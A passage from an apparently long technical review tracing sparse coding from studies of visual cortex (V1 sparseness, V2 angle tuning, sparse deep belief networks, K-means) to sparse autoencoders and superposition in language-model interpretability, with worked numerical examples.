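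To find out how much information the strong responses carry, Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images the monkey had seen. Using all the cells, it was right 54 per cent of the time for one monkey and 38 per cent for the other, against 0.04 per cent by chance. When they kept only the strongest 0.5 per cent of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28 and 21 per cent. Removing only those strongest responses also cut accuracy by about half. Although few cells respond strongly, many of the others carry some information, since reaching 99 per cent of the full performance took the strongest 40 per cent of responses in one monkey and 30 per cent in the other.

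Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, came to a different view of the weak responses. They imaged V1 in mice, with a median of 560 cells per recording. In the main set of recordings, from 14 anaesthetised animals, 85 per cent of the cells responded to at least one of 200 images, but only 2.5 per cent responded to any given image, compared with 12.5 per cent for each direction of a moving grating. Two images shared only about 5 per cent of their responding cells, the opposite of the pattern in the table. Yet the same recordings had a population sparseness of only 0.36, which is lower than for an exponential distribution. A code can therefore look very sparse or only moderately sparse depending on whether one counts significant responses or computes S.

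Yoshida and Ohki then tried to reconstruct the images from the activity. They described each image by 1,248 Gabor filter outputs and predicted each output as a weighted sum of the cells' responses. The correlation between the reconstructed and original pixels was 0.33 across recordings, enough for rough structure. Using only the cells strongly related to a given filter output worked as well or slightly better, and they concluded that the remaining cells degrade the reconstruction. The method may explain part of the disagreement with Tang and colleagues. A weighted sum over hundreds of cells, fitted to a few hundred images, can pick up noise from cells that contribute little, so dropping those cells can help even if they carry some information.

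More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the task. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* (2026) examines the responses of 17,631 to 21,469 V1 cells in each of five mice to gratings tilted between 43 and 47 degrees. Information about small differences in tilt kept increasing as the analysis included more cells. A large population therefore helps distinguish nearly identical gratings, even if a few cells are enough for a rough picture of a scene.

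A figure such as 0.5 per cent may not apply to the whole of V1, because Tang and colleagues imaged only cells in layer 2, near the surface. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 units at all depths in two macaques. They compared responses to an image flashed while the monkey fixated with responses after the monkey's own eye movements across the same image. More units responded in free viewing, 86 per cent against 53 per cent, but lifetime sparseness rose significantly only in the upper layers.

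### The same cells for every image

The sparseness of a population's response to one image does not show whether the next image activates different cells. To measure this, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, use the average correlation between the population's responses to different stimuli. This index is 1 for the invented counts in the table, where every image produces the same pattern. It would be −0.33 if a different cell fired the 9 spikes for each image, and close to 0 in a large population with a different strongly active cell for each image. Lehky and colleagues call a code pseudosparse if it has the statistics of a sparse code but a high index.

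They applied the index to existing recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex, and in every data set it was at least 0.59. With 66 V1 cells from one monkey, it was 0.78 for both gratings and natural images. With 44 cells from another, it was 0.59 for gratings and 0.67 for natural images. Cells with higher average responses to the gratings also had higher average responses to the natural images, with a correlation of 0.99 across cells in both monkeys.

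How much this counts against the response claim depends on how one treats background firing. In a model that Lehky and colleagues built, differences in spontaneous activity between cells are a main source of high values. Suppose that, in the invented counts, a different cell fires 9 spikes for each image, and cell A adds 20 spikes of its own to every image. The index rises from −0.33 to 0.84, though the images affect the cells exactly as before. Tang and colleagues avoid this by measuring the change in each cell's brightness from its baseline and comparing it with that cell's own peak. Their method suits the question of which cells an image activates. But spontaneous spikes also use energy, so the total matters for Barlow's economy of impulses, and by that measure Lehky and colleagues have found a real departure from a sparse code.

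### The spectrum of population activity

We can also describe a population by the dimensions its activity uses. Principal component analysis of many cells' responses to many images gives the variance along each component, and the list of these variances from largest to smallest is the spectrum. Stringer and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, measured the spectrum for natural images in awake mice and found that the variance of the nth component was proportional to 1/n. The result held after they removed the similar fall-off in the images themselves, so it was not just a consequence of the image statistics.

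A 1/n spectrum lies between those expected from a low-dimensional code and from a maximally sparse, uncorrelated one. If the population used only a few dimensions, as theories of low-dimensional coding propose, the variances would drop steeply. If every image activated its own small set of cells, unrelated to the sets for other images, the variance would be spread almost evenly and the spectrum would be nearly flat. With 1,000 components, the first ten hold 1 per cent of the variance when the spectrum is flat, 39 per cent when it falls as 1/n and 94 per cent when it falls as 1/n².

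Stringer and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason for this intermediate form. If the variances fall more slowly than a critical rate, so much of the activity goes to fine detail that two nearly identical images can produce very different responses. If the nth variance is proportional to n to the power −α, the critical value is α = 1 + 2/D, where D is the number of dimensions of the input. D is very large for natural images, so the critical value is close to 1. On this reading, V1 spreads its activity over as many dimensions as it can while keeping its responses smooth.

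Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, dispute part of the explanation. They calculated how accurately an ideal decoder could estimate the stimulus from a noisy population with a given α. Accuracy falls as α rises above the critical value but stays constant below it, even though the responses there are no longer smooth. They argue that energy use rules out flatter spectra, because a flatter spectrum requires more activity for the same information. This trade-off between economy and accuracy is much like the one in the computation claim. But they measure energy as the sum of the squared responses, and penalizing that sum does not produce sparse codes. The spectrum of V1 could therefore reflect a code that is economical but not sparse.

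Later measurements differ on the exact shape of the eigenspectrum. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, also found an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, but they recorded only 166 cells and say larger recordings are needed. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a power law in people. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) uses new estimation methods for noisy data and finds that mouse V1 follows two power laws, one for the early components and a steeper one for the late ones. This makes the code substantially lower-dimensional than Stringer and colleagues thought, and so further from a maximally sparse and uncorrelated code.

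The spectrum alone cannot settle the response claim, because it does not depend on which cells carry the activity. Rotating the axes of the population replaces each cell with a mixture of all the cells and leaves every variance in the spectrum unchanged, yet it could turn a code with a few active cells into one where all of them are active. The spectrum does rule out a population whose cells are all equally variable and uncorrelated. The imaging studies are better evidence on the number of active cells, and they support the response claim in a limited form. In the upper layers of V1, a small and mostly different group of cells responds strongly to each natural image, on top of uneven background firing and weaker responses that still carry information.

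### Competition between cells

The computation claim requires cells to suppress one another as in explaining away, and Vinje and Gallant's recordings contain some evidence that they do. Widening the movie beyond the classical receptive field changed the response in 29 per cent of the frames, and suppression was about 4.5 times as common as excitation. The responses of different cells also became less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each cell's responses to a movie as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors of two cells, which is 0 degrees if their responses are proportional and 90 degrees if they never respond to the same frames. The mean angle rose from 51 degrees for small patches to 67 degrees for large ones.

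Competition between units in a sparse code would have both effects, but so might simpler mechanisms such as contrast gain control, which reduces a cell's response when the contrast around its receptive field is high. Vinje and Gallant list gain control among the functions others had proposed for the surround, and suggest that sparse coding could unify these functions. Their data do not show that the suppression depends on how much two cells' preferred patterns overlap, as it does in the 1996 model.

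Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, recorded many cells at once in V1 of anaesthetised cats watching natural movies. They compared the recordings with a sparse coding network and with a control model without competition, in which each unit filters the image and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Both models reproduced the roughly exponential distribution of firing rates across the cells. Only the sparse coding model also reproduced the correlations between cells, which were small even when their receptive fields overlapped heavily. Overlapping filters tend to respond together when they act independently, and explaining away in the sparse coding network prevents this.

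This is the most direct support for the computation claim among these studies. Sparse firing alone is weak support, since the control model produced it too. The evidence is still thin because it comes from two recording sessions, and a different model with some other kind of inhibition might match the correlations as well.

### Sparseness in growing ferrets

To test the computation claim, Berkes and colleagues reasoned that a system that learns to make its responses sparse should become sparser with visual experience. They checked this prediction in a sparse coding model with 48 units, trained on 9 by 9 pixel patches of natural images. Both lifetime and population sparseness rose steadily during training.

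Ferrets are useful for this test because their eyes open late, about a month after birth. Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets aged between 29 and 151 days, with 16 electrodes each, while the animals watched scenes from a movie. All three of their sparseness measures fell with age, with a rank correlation of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the share of recording sites inactive at a given moment. Statistical dependence between the sites increased over the same period. Each electrode picked up several cells, and summing their activity lowers the measured sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between ages, which is right as long as an electrode picks up about as many cells in a young ferret as in an adult.

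Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that the prediction does not follow from sparse coding. They used a spiking network, published earlier with Murphy, whose firing thresholds adjust during training. When the network started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, all three measures of sparseness fell during training, even as the units developed oriented receptive fields that matched those of macaque cells well. When it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition, sparseness rose, and the network ended up in nearly the same state.

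The 1996 model behaved the same way. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran Olshausen and Field's own code and changed only the initial size of the random basis functions. Sparseness rose during training when the basis functions started large and fell when they started small. A unit with a small basis function needs a large coefficient to contribute much, and the penalty discourages large coefficients. For example, suppose the penalty is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, λ is 0.1 and the input has length 1. A basis function of length 0.05 has an inner product with the input of at most 0.05, which is less than λ, so its coefficient stays at zero. As the basis functions grow during training, more of them come into use.

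The reply shows that falling sparseness does not refute the computation claim. It also makes the developmental data much less useful as a test, because a model that can become either more or less sparse fits any trend. To get a prediction from the model, someone would have to measure the thresholds and inhibition of V1 cells at eye opening and use those values as its starting point.

### Sparseness under anaesthesia

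The other experiment by Berkes and colleagues used adult animals, so it doesn't depend on a starting state. It concerned the connections between units, which explaining away requires. For example, if two units have activities x₁ and x₂ and the input is y = x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2, the sparse solutions are x₁ = 2 with x₂ = 0, and x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1.54. With weaker connections between the units, each accounts for the input separately, and both become active. In the 48-unit model, weakening the connections lowered all three measures of sparseness.

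Berkes and colleagues cite evidence that light isoflurane anaesthesia disrupts connections within cortex and from higher areas, while leaving the input to V1 mostly intact. If those connections make V1 activity sparse, anaesthesia should reduce sparseness. They recorded 39 units in three rats that watched a film shot from the head of a person walking in the woods, first awake and then at four depths of anaesthesia. Sparseness increased with the dose on all three measures they used. They concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness, and that the high values in earlier studies were mostly a side effect of selective cells or of anaesthesia.

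The weak point is the assumption that anaesthesia acts like weaker connections in the model. Firing rates fell as the dose rose, and a paper that Berkes and colleagues cite reports that such anaesthetics also strengthen inhibition in cortex. In Zylberberg and DeWeese's simulations, activity was sparser when inhibition was strong and thresholds were high, so a sparse coding network under that kind of anaesthetic might also become sparser. Lower firing rates can also raise S directly, just as adding spikes to every count lowers it, though Berkes and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that ignores such shifts.

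The anaesthesia result therefore counts against the computation claim only to the extent that isoflurane weakens competition in V1 more than it strengthens inhibition, which the recordings did not measure. The evidence for the claim consists of the surround effects, which gain control might also explain, and the correlations in two sessions with anaesthetised cats. None of this evidence shows whether V1 makes the trade-off that defines sparse coding. Testing this would require suppressing particular cells and checking whether others with overlapping receptive fields take over their part of the image.

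## Sparse deep belief networks and the comparison with visual area V2

V1 sends much of its output to V2, the second visual area of cortex. One way to model V2 is to run sparse coding twice, the second time on the coefficients from the first. Lee (2010), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, reports that this was hard to get working and suggests two reasons. Sparse coding assumes that its inputs are not sparse, but the coefficients from the first run are. Inference also takes a lot of computation, because each input requires its own optimisation. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* (2007), therefore started from a model with fast inference, the restricted Boltzmann machine, and made it sparse.

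### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has a layer of visible units v, which hold the input, and a layer of hidden units h, each of which is either 0 or 1. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and units in the same layer do not connect. The model gives each joint state of the two layers an energy:

E(v, h) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ vᵢ² − (1/σ²)(Σᵢ cᵢvᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σᵢⱼ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ)

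Here wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, cᵢ and bⱼ are the units' biases, and σ is the size of the noise on the visible units. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E), so low-energy states are the likely ones. It follows that

P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = logistic((bⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ)/σ²)

where logistic(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). In the other direction, once the hidden units are known, each visible unit has a normal distribution with mean cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ and variance σ². The hidden layer thus rebuilds the input as a sum of weight vectors, and the weights of one hidden unit play the part of an atom.

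Inference differs from sparse coding, though, because each hidden unit's probability depends only on the input, so there is no explaining away. Suppose the weights are the three atoms in the plane, each hidden unit has a bias of −0.75, and σ² = 0.1. The input d2 turns on the second unit with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.08, which looks like a sparse code. But doubling the input raises the probability for the first and third units to 0.92, while sparse coding with λ = 0.1 would still use only d2, with a coefficient of 1.9.

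Training an RBM means adjusting the weights and biases to make the training data more probable. The exact gradient requires averages over everything the model could generate, which is too expensive, so researchers use an approximation called contrastive divergence. It computes the hidden units from a training example, reconstructs the visible units from them, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight then changes by

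Δwᵢⱼ = α(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩reconstruction)

where α is the learning rate and the brackets are averages. Learning stops when the reconstructions show the same correlations between visible and hidden units as the data.

Hinton, Osindero and Teh showed in 2006 how to stack these machines into a deep belief network. One trains the first RBM, freezes it, trains a second RBM on the values of the first one's hidden units, and repeats this for each further layer. In some cases each new layer provably improves a lower bound on the probability of the data, if it has at least as many units as the layer below.

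### A target for each unit's average

RBMs tend to learn codes in which many units are active. The usual penalty on the sum of coefficient sizes doesn't transfer easily, Lee explains, because the hidden units are random and binary. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng instead added this term to the training objective:

λ Σⱼ (p − (1/m) Σₗ P(hⱼ = 1 | v⁽ˡ⁾))²

The inner sum over the m training patches gives the average activity of unit j. The penalty grows as this average rises above or falls below a low target p.

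The 1996 penalty sums the coefficients for each patch, so a patch that needs many atoms is penalised more. The 2007 penalty has no term for the number of units active on a particular patch. With 400 units and a target of 0.02, it is zero if each patch activates eight units and all units are used equally often. It is also zero if all 400 units respond to the same 2 per cent of patches, or if every unit has a 2 per cent chance of being on whatever the patch. The penalty therefore pushes the average number of active units per patch towards eight without limiting the number for any one patch. It regulates something close to lifetime sparseness and leaves population sparseness to the rest of the objective. Lee argues that this works because fitting the data still rewards units for responding differently to different patches.

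In practice, the sparsity step changed only the biases. A unit that is on too often gets a lower bias, which acts as a higher threshold, and a unit that is on too rarely gets a higher bias. The spiking network of Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese later adjusted its thresholds in much the same way.

### Angles in the model and in monkeys

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng trained the first layer on 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, taken from 2,000 of van Hateren's photographs. This layer had 400 hidden units for 196 pixels, and its weight vectors became oriented, Gabor-like patterns. The second layer had 200 units and a sparsity target of 0.05. Because it had fewer units than the first, the guarantee about the lower bound does not apply. Most of its weights were close to zero. The few large positive ones connected to first-layer edges that lie along one line, forming a contour, or edges that meet, forming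 a corner or a junction.

The biological data came from Ito and Komatsu (2004), in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*. They recorded 114 neurons in the superficial layer of V2 while two macaques fixated. Each stimulus consisted of two half-lines running from the centre of the cell's receptive field, each in one of 12 directions. The responses of 91 neurons depended on the angle, and about a quarter of the 114 were highly selective for one angle.

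Lee, Ekanadham and Ng ran the same test on the network. They moved the angles over the patch to find where each second-layer unit responded most, and took all measurements there. They then compared the model with the monkeys on five distributions. One was the preferred angle size. The other four described tolerance, meaning how far either line, the size of the angle or its orientation could change before the response fell below 80 per cent of its peak.

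| Network or animal | Units preferring an angle of 60 to 120 degrees |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network without the sparsity penalty | 2% |
| Sparse deep belief network | 17% |
| Macaque V2 | 22% |

Without the sparsity penalty, RBMs trained on natural images usually learn diffuse patterns. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng sometimes got one to learn oriented edges with long training and the right settings, but even then the second layer contained few corners. Two years later, in *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) found that a larger network, which applied the same filters at every image position, did not learn oriented edges without the penalty.

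The match with the monkeys is less certain than it appears in the table. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng judged that the distributions agreed "fairly well" along many dimensions, but they did not run the kind of significance test that van Hateren and van der Schaaf had used for V1. They also made several choices that could affect the result. Following Ito and Komatsu, they excluded units that did not respond strongly to lines and corners. They identified these units by generating random blurry patterns and scaling them so that about 5 per cent of the second-layer units responded maximally to them. They set the contrast of the angles so that the strongest 0.5 per cent of single-bar stimuli pushed first-layer activations above one half. They report that the results hardly depended on σ and λ, but they do not report the same for the targets p, which turned out to matter.

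The benchmark is also fairly easy to meet. Ito and Komatsu doubted that their cells were specific angle detectors, because a cell's best half-line alone drove it about as strongly as its best angle. In *Visual Cortex*, a commentary on their study, Boynton and Hegdé (2004) built a hypothetical V2 neuron that only adds the outputs of two V1 cells with different preferred orientations. Its responses closely resembled those of one of the recorded neurons. The model could not account for cells that respond to an angle but not to its separate lines, because such responses require some nonlinear combination. A population of these summing neurons was also less selective for curved arcs than real V2 cells. Still, a network can reproduce many of the measured response patterns just by connecting each second-layer unit to a couple of oriented filters. The distribution of preferred angles is more informative,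 because it depends on which filters the learning rule combines.

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng also tested their units on some of the shapes that Hegdé and Van Essen had used to test V2 neurons. More units preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and far fewer preferred three lines meeting at a point, which agreed with the recordings. They wrote that the results by "no means" indicate that cortex is a sparse RBM, and may instead suggest that contours, corners and junctions are fundamental to the statistics of natural images.

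### The same units from K-means

That second reading gained support when a much simpler method gave similar results. K-means sorts data into K groups by assigning each data point to the nearest of K centres, moving each centre to the mean of its points, and repeating. It can be seen as a network of K units, with exactly one active for each input. In *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm for Modeling Visual Area V2 Neurons* (2012), Hu, Qi and Zhang relaxed this rule by activating the units for the L nearest centres, then stacked two such layers as in a deep belief network.

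They trained 200 centres in each layer on patches from ten photographs, with 3 active in the first layer and 10 in the second. The first layer learned oriented edges, and the second learned corners and conjunctions of edges. On Ito and Komatsu's angles, all five of the model's distributions were similar to those of the sparse deep belief network and the monkeys. A longer version, *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), reported training times of 69 and 43 seconds for the two layers, compared with about 2,500 and 2,700 seconds for the sparse deep belief network. The two methods have no common stopping point, so Hu and colleagues timed each until the results looked alike.

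Hu and colleagues also retrained the sparse deep belief network with different second-layer targets. At a target of 0.02, the second-layer units looked much like the first-layer ones. Corners appeared at 0.03 and 0.04, and the units grew more complex as the target rose. They concluded that the results depend on a nonlinear step after the first layer, without which two layers are equivalent to one, and on a second layer that is not too sparse.

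This result shows that the details of the 2007 model are unnecessary for producing V2-like units. Sparsity may still matter, because K-means with 3 active units out of 200 is a very sparse code. K-means has no probability model of images and never rebuilds a patch as a sum of atoms. It limits the number of active units per patch, whereas the sparse RBM limits each unit's average activity, yet both produce V2-like units. We therefore can't infer from the match with V2 which kind of sparsity cortex uses, or whether it computes anything like a sparse code. More sparsity is not always better, since the agreement with V2 disappears when the second layer is as sparse as the first. The best evidence for sparsity is still the 2 per cent figure without the sparsity penalty, but it comes from one kind of network that is hard to train well.

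### Sparse autoencoders before 2015

While some researchers compared these networks with cortex, others wanted features that would help a computer recognise objects. Some of them used autoencoders, in which an encoder turns the input into a code and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. If the code has as many units as the input, the network can copy the input, so it needs another constraint, such as sparsity, to make it find structure.

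Ranzato, Poultney and colleagues, in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations with an Energy-Based Model* (2006), built a sparse autoencoder with the explicit aim of avoiding the slow inference of the 1996 method. For an input x and a code z, their system minimises

½‖z − Wₑx‖² + ½‖x − W_d s(z)‖²

where Wₑ and W_d are the weights of the encoder and decoder. The function s is a logistic curve with a threshold that follows the recent average of each unit's input, so each unit comes on for only a few inputs. The first term measures how well the encoder predicts the code, and the second how well the decoder rebuilds the input from it. For each training example, the algorithm starts from the encoder's guess, adjusts z to lower the total, and then updates both sets of weights. After the first few thousand examples, this adjustment took only four steps on average. Once training is over, the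 encoder alone gives a good code in a single pass.

As in the sparse RBM, each unit is sparse over time, meaning it is rarely active. Ranzato and colleagues preferred this to sparsity across units, which usually needs extra normalisation to stop the same few units from being active for every input. Their system learned localized, oriented filters from 100,000 natural image patches in under half an hour. It learned pen strokes from handwritten digits.

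They then used the digit filters as the starting weights for the first layer of a network that classifies digits, a method called unsupervised pretraining. The error rate on the MNIST test set fell from 0.70 to 0.60 per cent, and from 0.49 to 0.39 per cent with artificially distorted images added to the training set. The 0.39 per cent rate was the lowest reported at the time, though not statistically different from the previous best of 0.40.

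Lee's penalty on average activity works for autoencoders as well, and by about 2011 it had a common form there. Instead of the squared difference, this version uses

Σⱼ [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))]

where ρ is the target, often 0.05, and ρ̂ⱼ is the average activity of hidden unit j over the training set. The sum is zero when every unit meets the target and grows without limit as any unit's average approaches 0 or 1. Ordinary backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight affects the error, can then train the whole network.

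Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, objected that such penalties do not guarantee a sparse code for each input. Their autoencoder computes all the hidden units, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The network is otherwise linear. On MNIST, k = 100 gave very local features, and k = 40 gave longer strokes that worked better for a simple classifier. With k = 10, the features became too global.

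Limiting how many units can be active for each input has its own weakness, because it doesn't require any particular unit to be active. When k was small from the start, a few units captured groups of training examples early on, and the others never became active enough to learn. Makhzani and Frey dealt with these "dead" units by starting training with k = 100 and gradually lowering it to the intended value, such as 15. The penalty on average activity avoids this problem because it also penalizes units that never fire.

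### Why pretraining faded and the autoencoder stayed

In 2006, most researchers thought that deep networks were too difficult to train from random weights, and *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) describes pretraining with RBMs as the first breakthrough. Much of the difficulty later disappeared thanks to faster processors, better initial weights and better activation functions, such as the rectified linear unit, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise. *Representation Learning* (2012) reports that, with these changes, layer-by-layer pretraining helped little or not at all if researchers trained for long enough on plenty of labelled data. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) accepts that pretraining was no longer necessary for the best results, but argues that it still helped optimisation and performance on new data.

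The benefit of unsupervised pretraining depended on the supply of labels. In *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014) pretrained an image classifier on unlabelled pictures and varied the number of labelled ones. With 50 unlabelled images for each labelled one, pretraining raised accuracy by 4.09 points, more than either of two standard methods for preventing overfitting. With equal numbers, it lowered accuracy by 0.67 points. Their autoencoder used no sparsity penalty, so the result concerns pretraining in general. By then the main benchmarks had large labelled sets, and the shortage of labels that made pretraining useful had become less common.

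This decline removed one use for sparse autoencoders, but there was still a need to describe unlabelled data by a small number of parts. Later training overwrites the weights of an autoencoder used for pretraining, and nobody needs to look at its code, whereas in data analysis the dictionary and the code are the result. RBMs suit data analysis less well because their hidden units are binary and, as Lee noted, they are better for tasks that don't require accurate reconstruction. An autoencoder can have graded coefficients, trains directly on reconstruction error, and needs only one pass to encode a new input.

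*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites the 2007 work of Lee and colleagues among the origins of today's sparse autoencoders, although their model was an RBM, and credits Makhzani and Frey with the rule of keeping only the k largest activations. Researchers now train sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models, whereas Lee, Ranzato and their colleagues trained their models on images.

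## From neurons as the code to neurons as the data

In the 1996 model, each coefficient stood for a cell in V1. The data were photographs, and Olshausen and Field compared the model's units with cells that physiologists had recorded. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model also has atoms and coefficients, but its data are the outputs of the language model's units. The coefficients belong to the autoencoder's hidden units, which are not part of the language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out this reversal in a footnote to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, writing that dictionary learning began with biological neurons as the sparse factors behind images, whereas "we treat neurons as the data to be explained". The equivalent in neuroscience would be to record from many V1 cells and run sparse coding on the recordings.

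The reversal also removes the old reason for expecting sparsity. In the V1 model the penalty falls on the activity of the neurons, so Barlow's argument about using few impulses could motivate it. In an SAE it falls on coefficients that exist only in the analysis. The network's units may all be active for every input, and each may take part in thousands of atoms. The usual reason for expecting their joint activity to be a sum of a few atoms combines two hypotheses about how networks represent properties of their input.

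### Features as directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out both. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If a network represents features in amounts x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. A well-known example comes from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that occur near it. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", so gender and royalty seem to correspond to directions. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input, because only the step from features to activation has to be linear. The format suits networks, whose units mostly compute weighted sums, since a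 unit in the next layer can pick out a feature with one such sum.

These directions need not line up with single units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features lie along the axes of two units, so each unit responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Polysemantic units alone therefore do not show that a network has more features than dimensions.

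The other hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have units. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so with more than m features, some directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present, an effect called interference. Interference stays small if the space has many dimensions, which leaves room for a very large number of directions nearly at right angles, and if features are rare, so that few are present at once.

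### Why rare features can share dimensions

To see whether training leads to such an arrangement, Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n invented features, each of which is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

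h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of biases, and the ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over many random inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and did not represent the rest, much as principal component analysis would. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU represented only the five most important features, however rare the features were.

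An example with two features and one dimension shows why. Shi and colleagues consider the case where each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. Storing only one feature and always guessing 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p. The alternative is to give the features opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This recovers both features exactly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the decoder misses both. Both are present with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². At p = 0.01, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing only one feature. Above p = 0.5, sharing is worse. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout from h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

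Three features can share a plane in the same way. Suppose the directions for French, dates and computer code are 120 degrees apart instead of 60. A text that contains only a date gives inner products of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 with the directions for French, dates and code. The ReLU removes the negative values and leaves (0, 1, 0), which is correct. A French text that contains code gives 0.5, −1 and 0.5, so the readout finds the right two features at half strength. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that text from one with none of them.

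How much these failures matter depends on how often features occur together. If five independent features are each present 5 per cent of the time, about 2 per cent of inputs contain two or more. If each is present half the time, 81 per cent do. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five equally important features, each present 5 per cent of the time, in two dimensions, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31, which the ReLU alone does not remove. The network learned slightly negative biases that let the ReLU remove it, and rescaled the directions to compensate.

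The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare and outnumber the dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues built both conditions into the data, and they wrote that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. They roughly meant a property that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to, which nobody can check by looking at the smaller network that exists.

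### Sparse autoencoders for activations

One response to superposition is to train networks that don't have it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this by forcing units to be active rarely, in the extreme case only one at a time. The units were still polysemantic. They explain this with a network that has a single on-or-off unit and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the unit comes on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the unit comes on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic unit even without superposition.

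The alternative is to analyse the network after training. If its activations are sums of a few feature directions out of a larger set, then finding those directions is the sparse coding problem with an overcomplete dictionary. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues used takes an activation x and computes

cᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + βᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ, with ‖dᵢ‖ = 1 for every i

The encoder produces the coefficients cᵢ, using a weight vector eᵢ and a bias βᵢ for each hidden unit. The decoder adds up the atoms dᵢ in those amounts to give the reconstruction x̂. The vector b is a learned offset, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

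‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ

The ReLU prevents negative coefficients, so the last term is the sum of their absolute values, one of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried in 1996. The main change from their method is the encoder, which computes the coefficients in a single step instead of adjusting them repeatedly, and so cannot perform explaining away in the same way.

The atoms have length 1 for the same reason as in ordinary sparse coding. Templeton and colleagues instead let the lengths vary and multiply each coefficient in the penalty by its atom's length, which has the same effect.

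The L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' sizes, also shrinks the coefficients that stay active, as it did with the three atoms in the plane. Several later SAEs avoid this by changing the sparsity penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them.

TopK autoencoders replace the penalty with Makhzani and Frey's rule of keeping only the k largest coefficients. k takes the place of λ, and its published values are commonly between 32 and 150. Every activation gets the same number of coefficients, whether it is simple or complicated. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more atoms than others.

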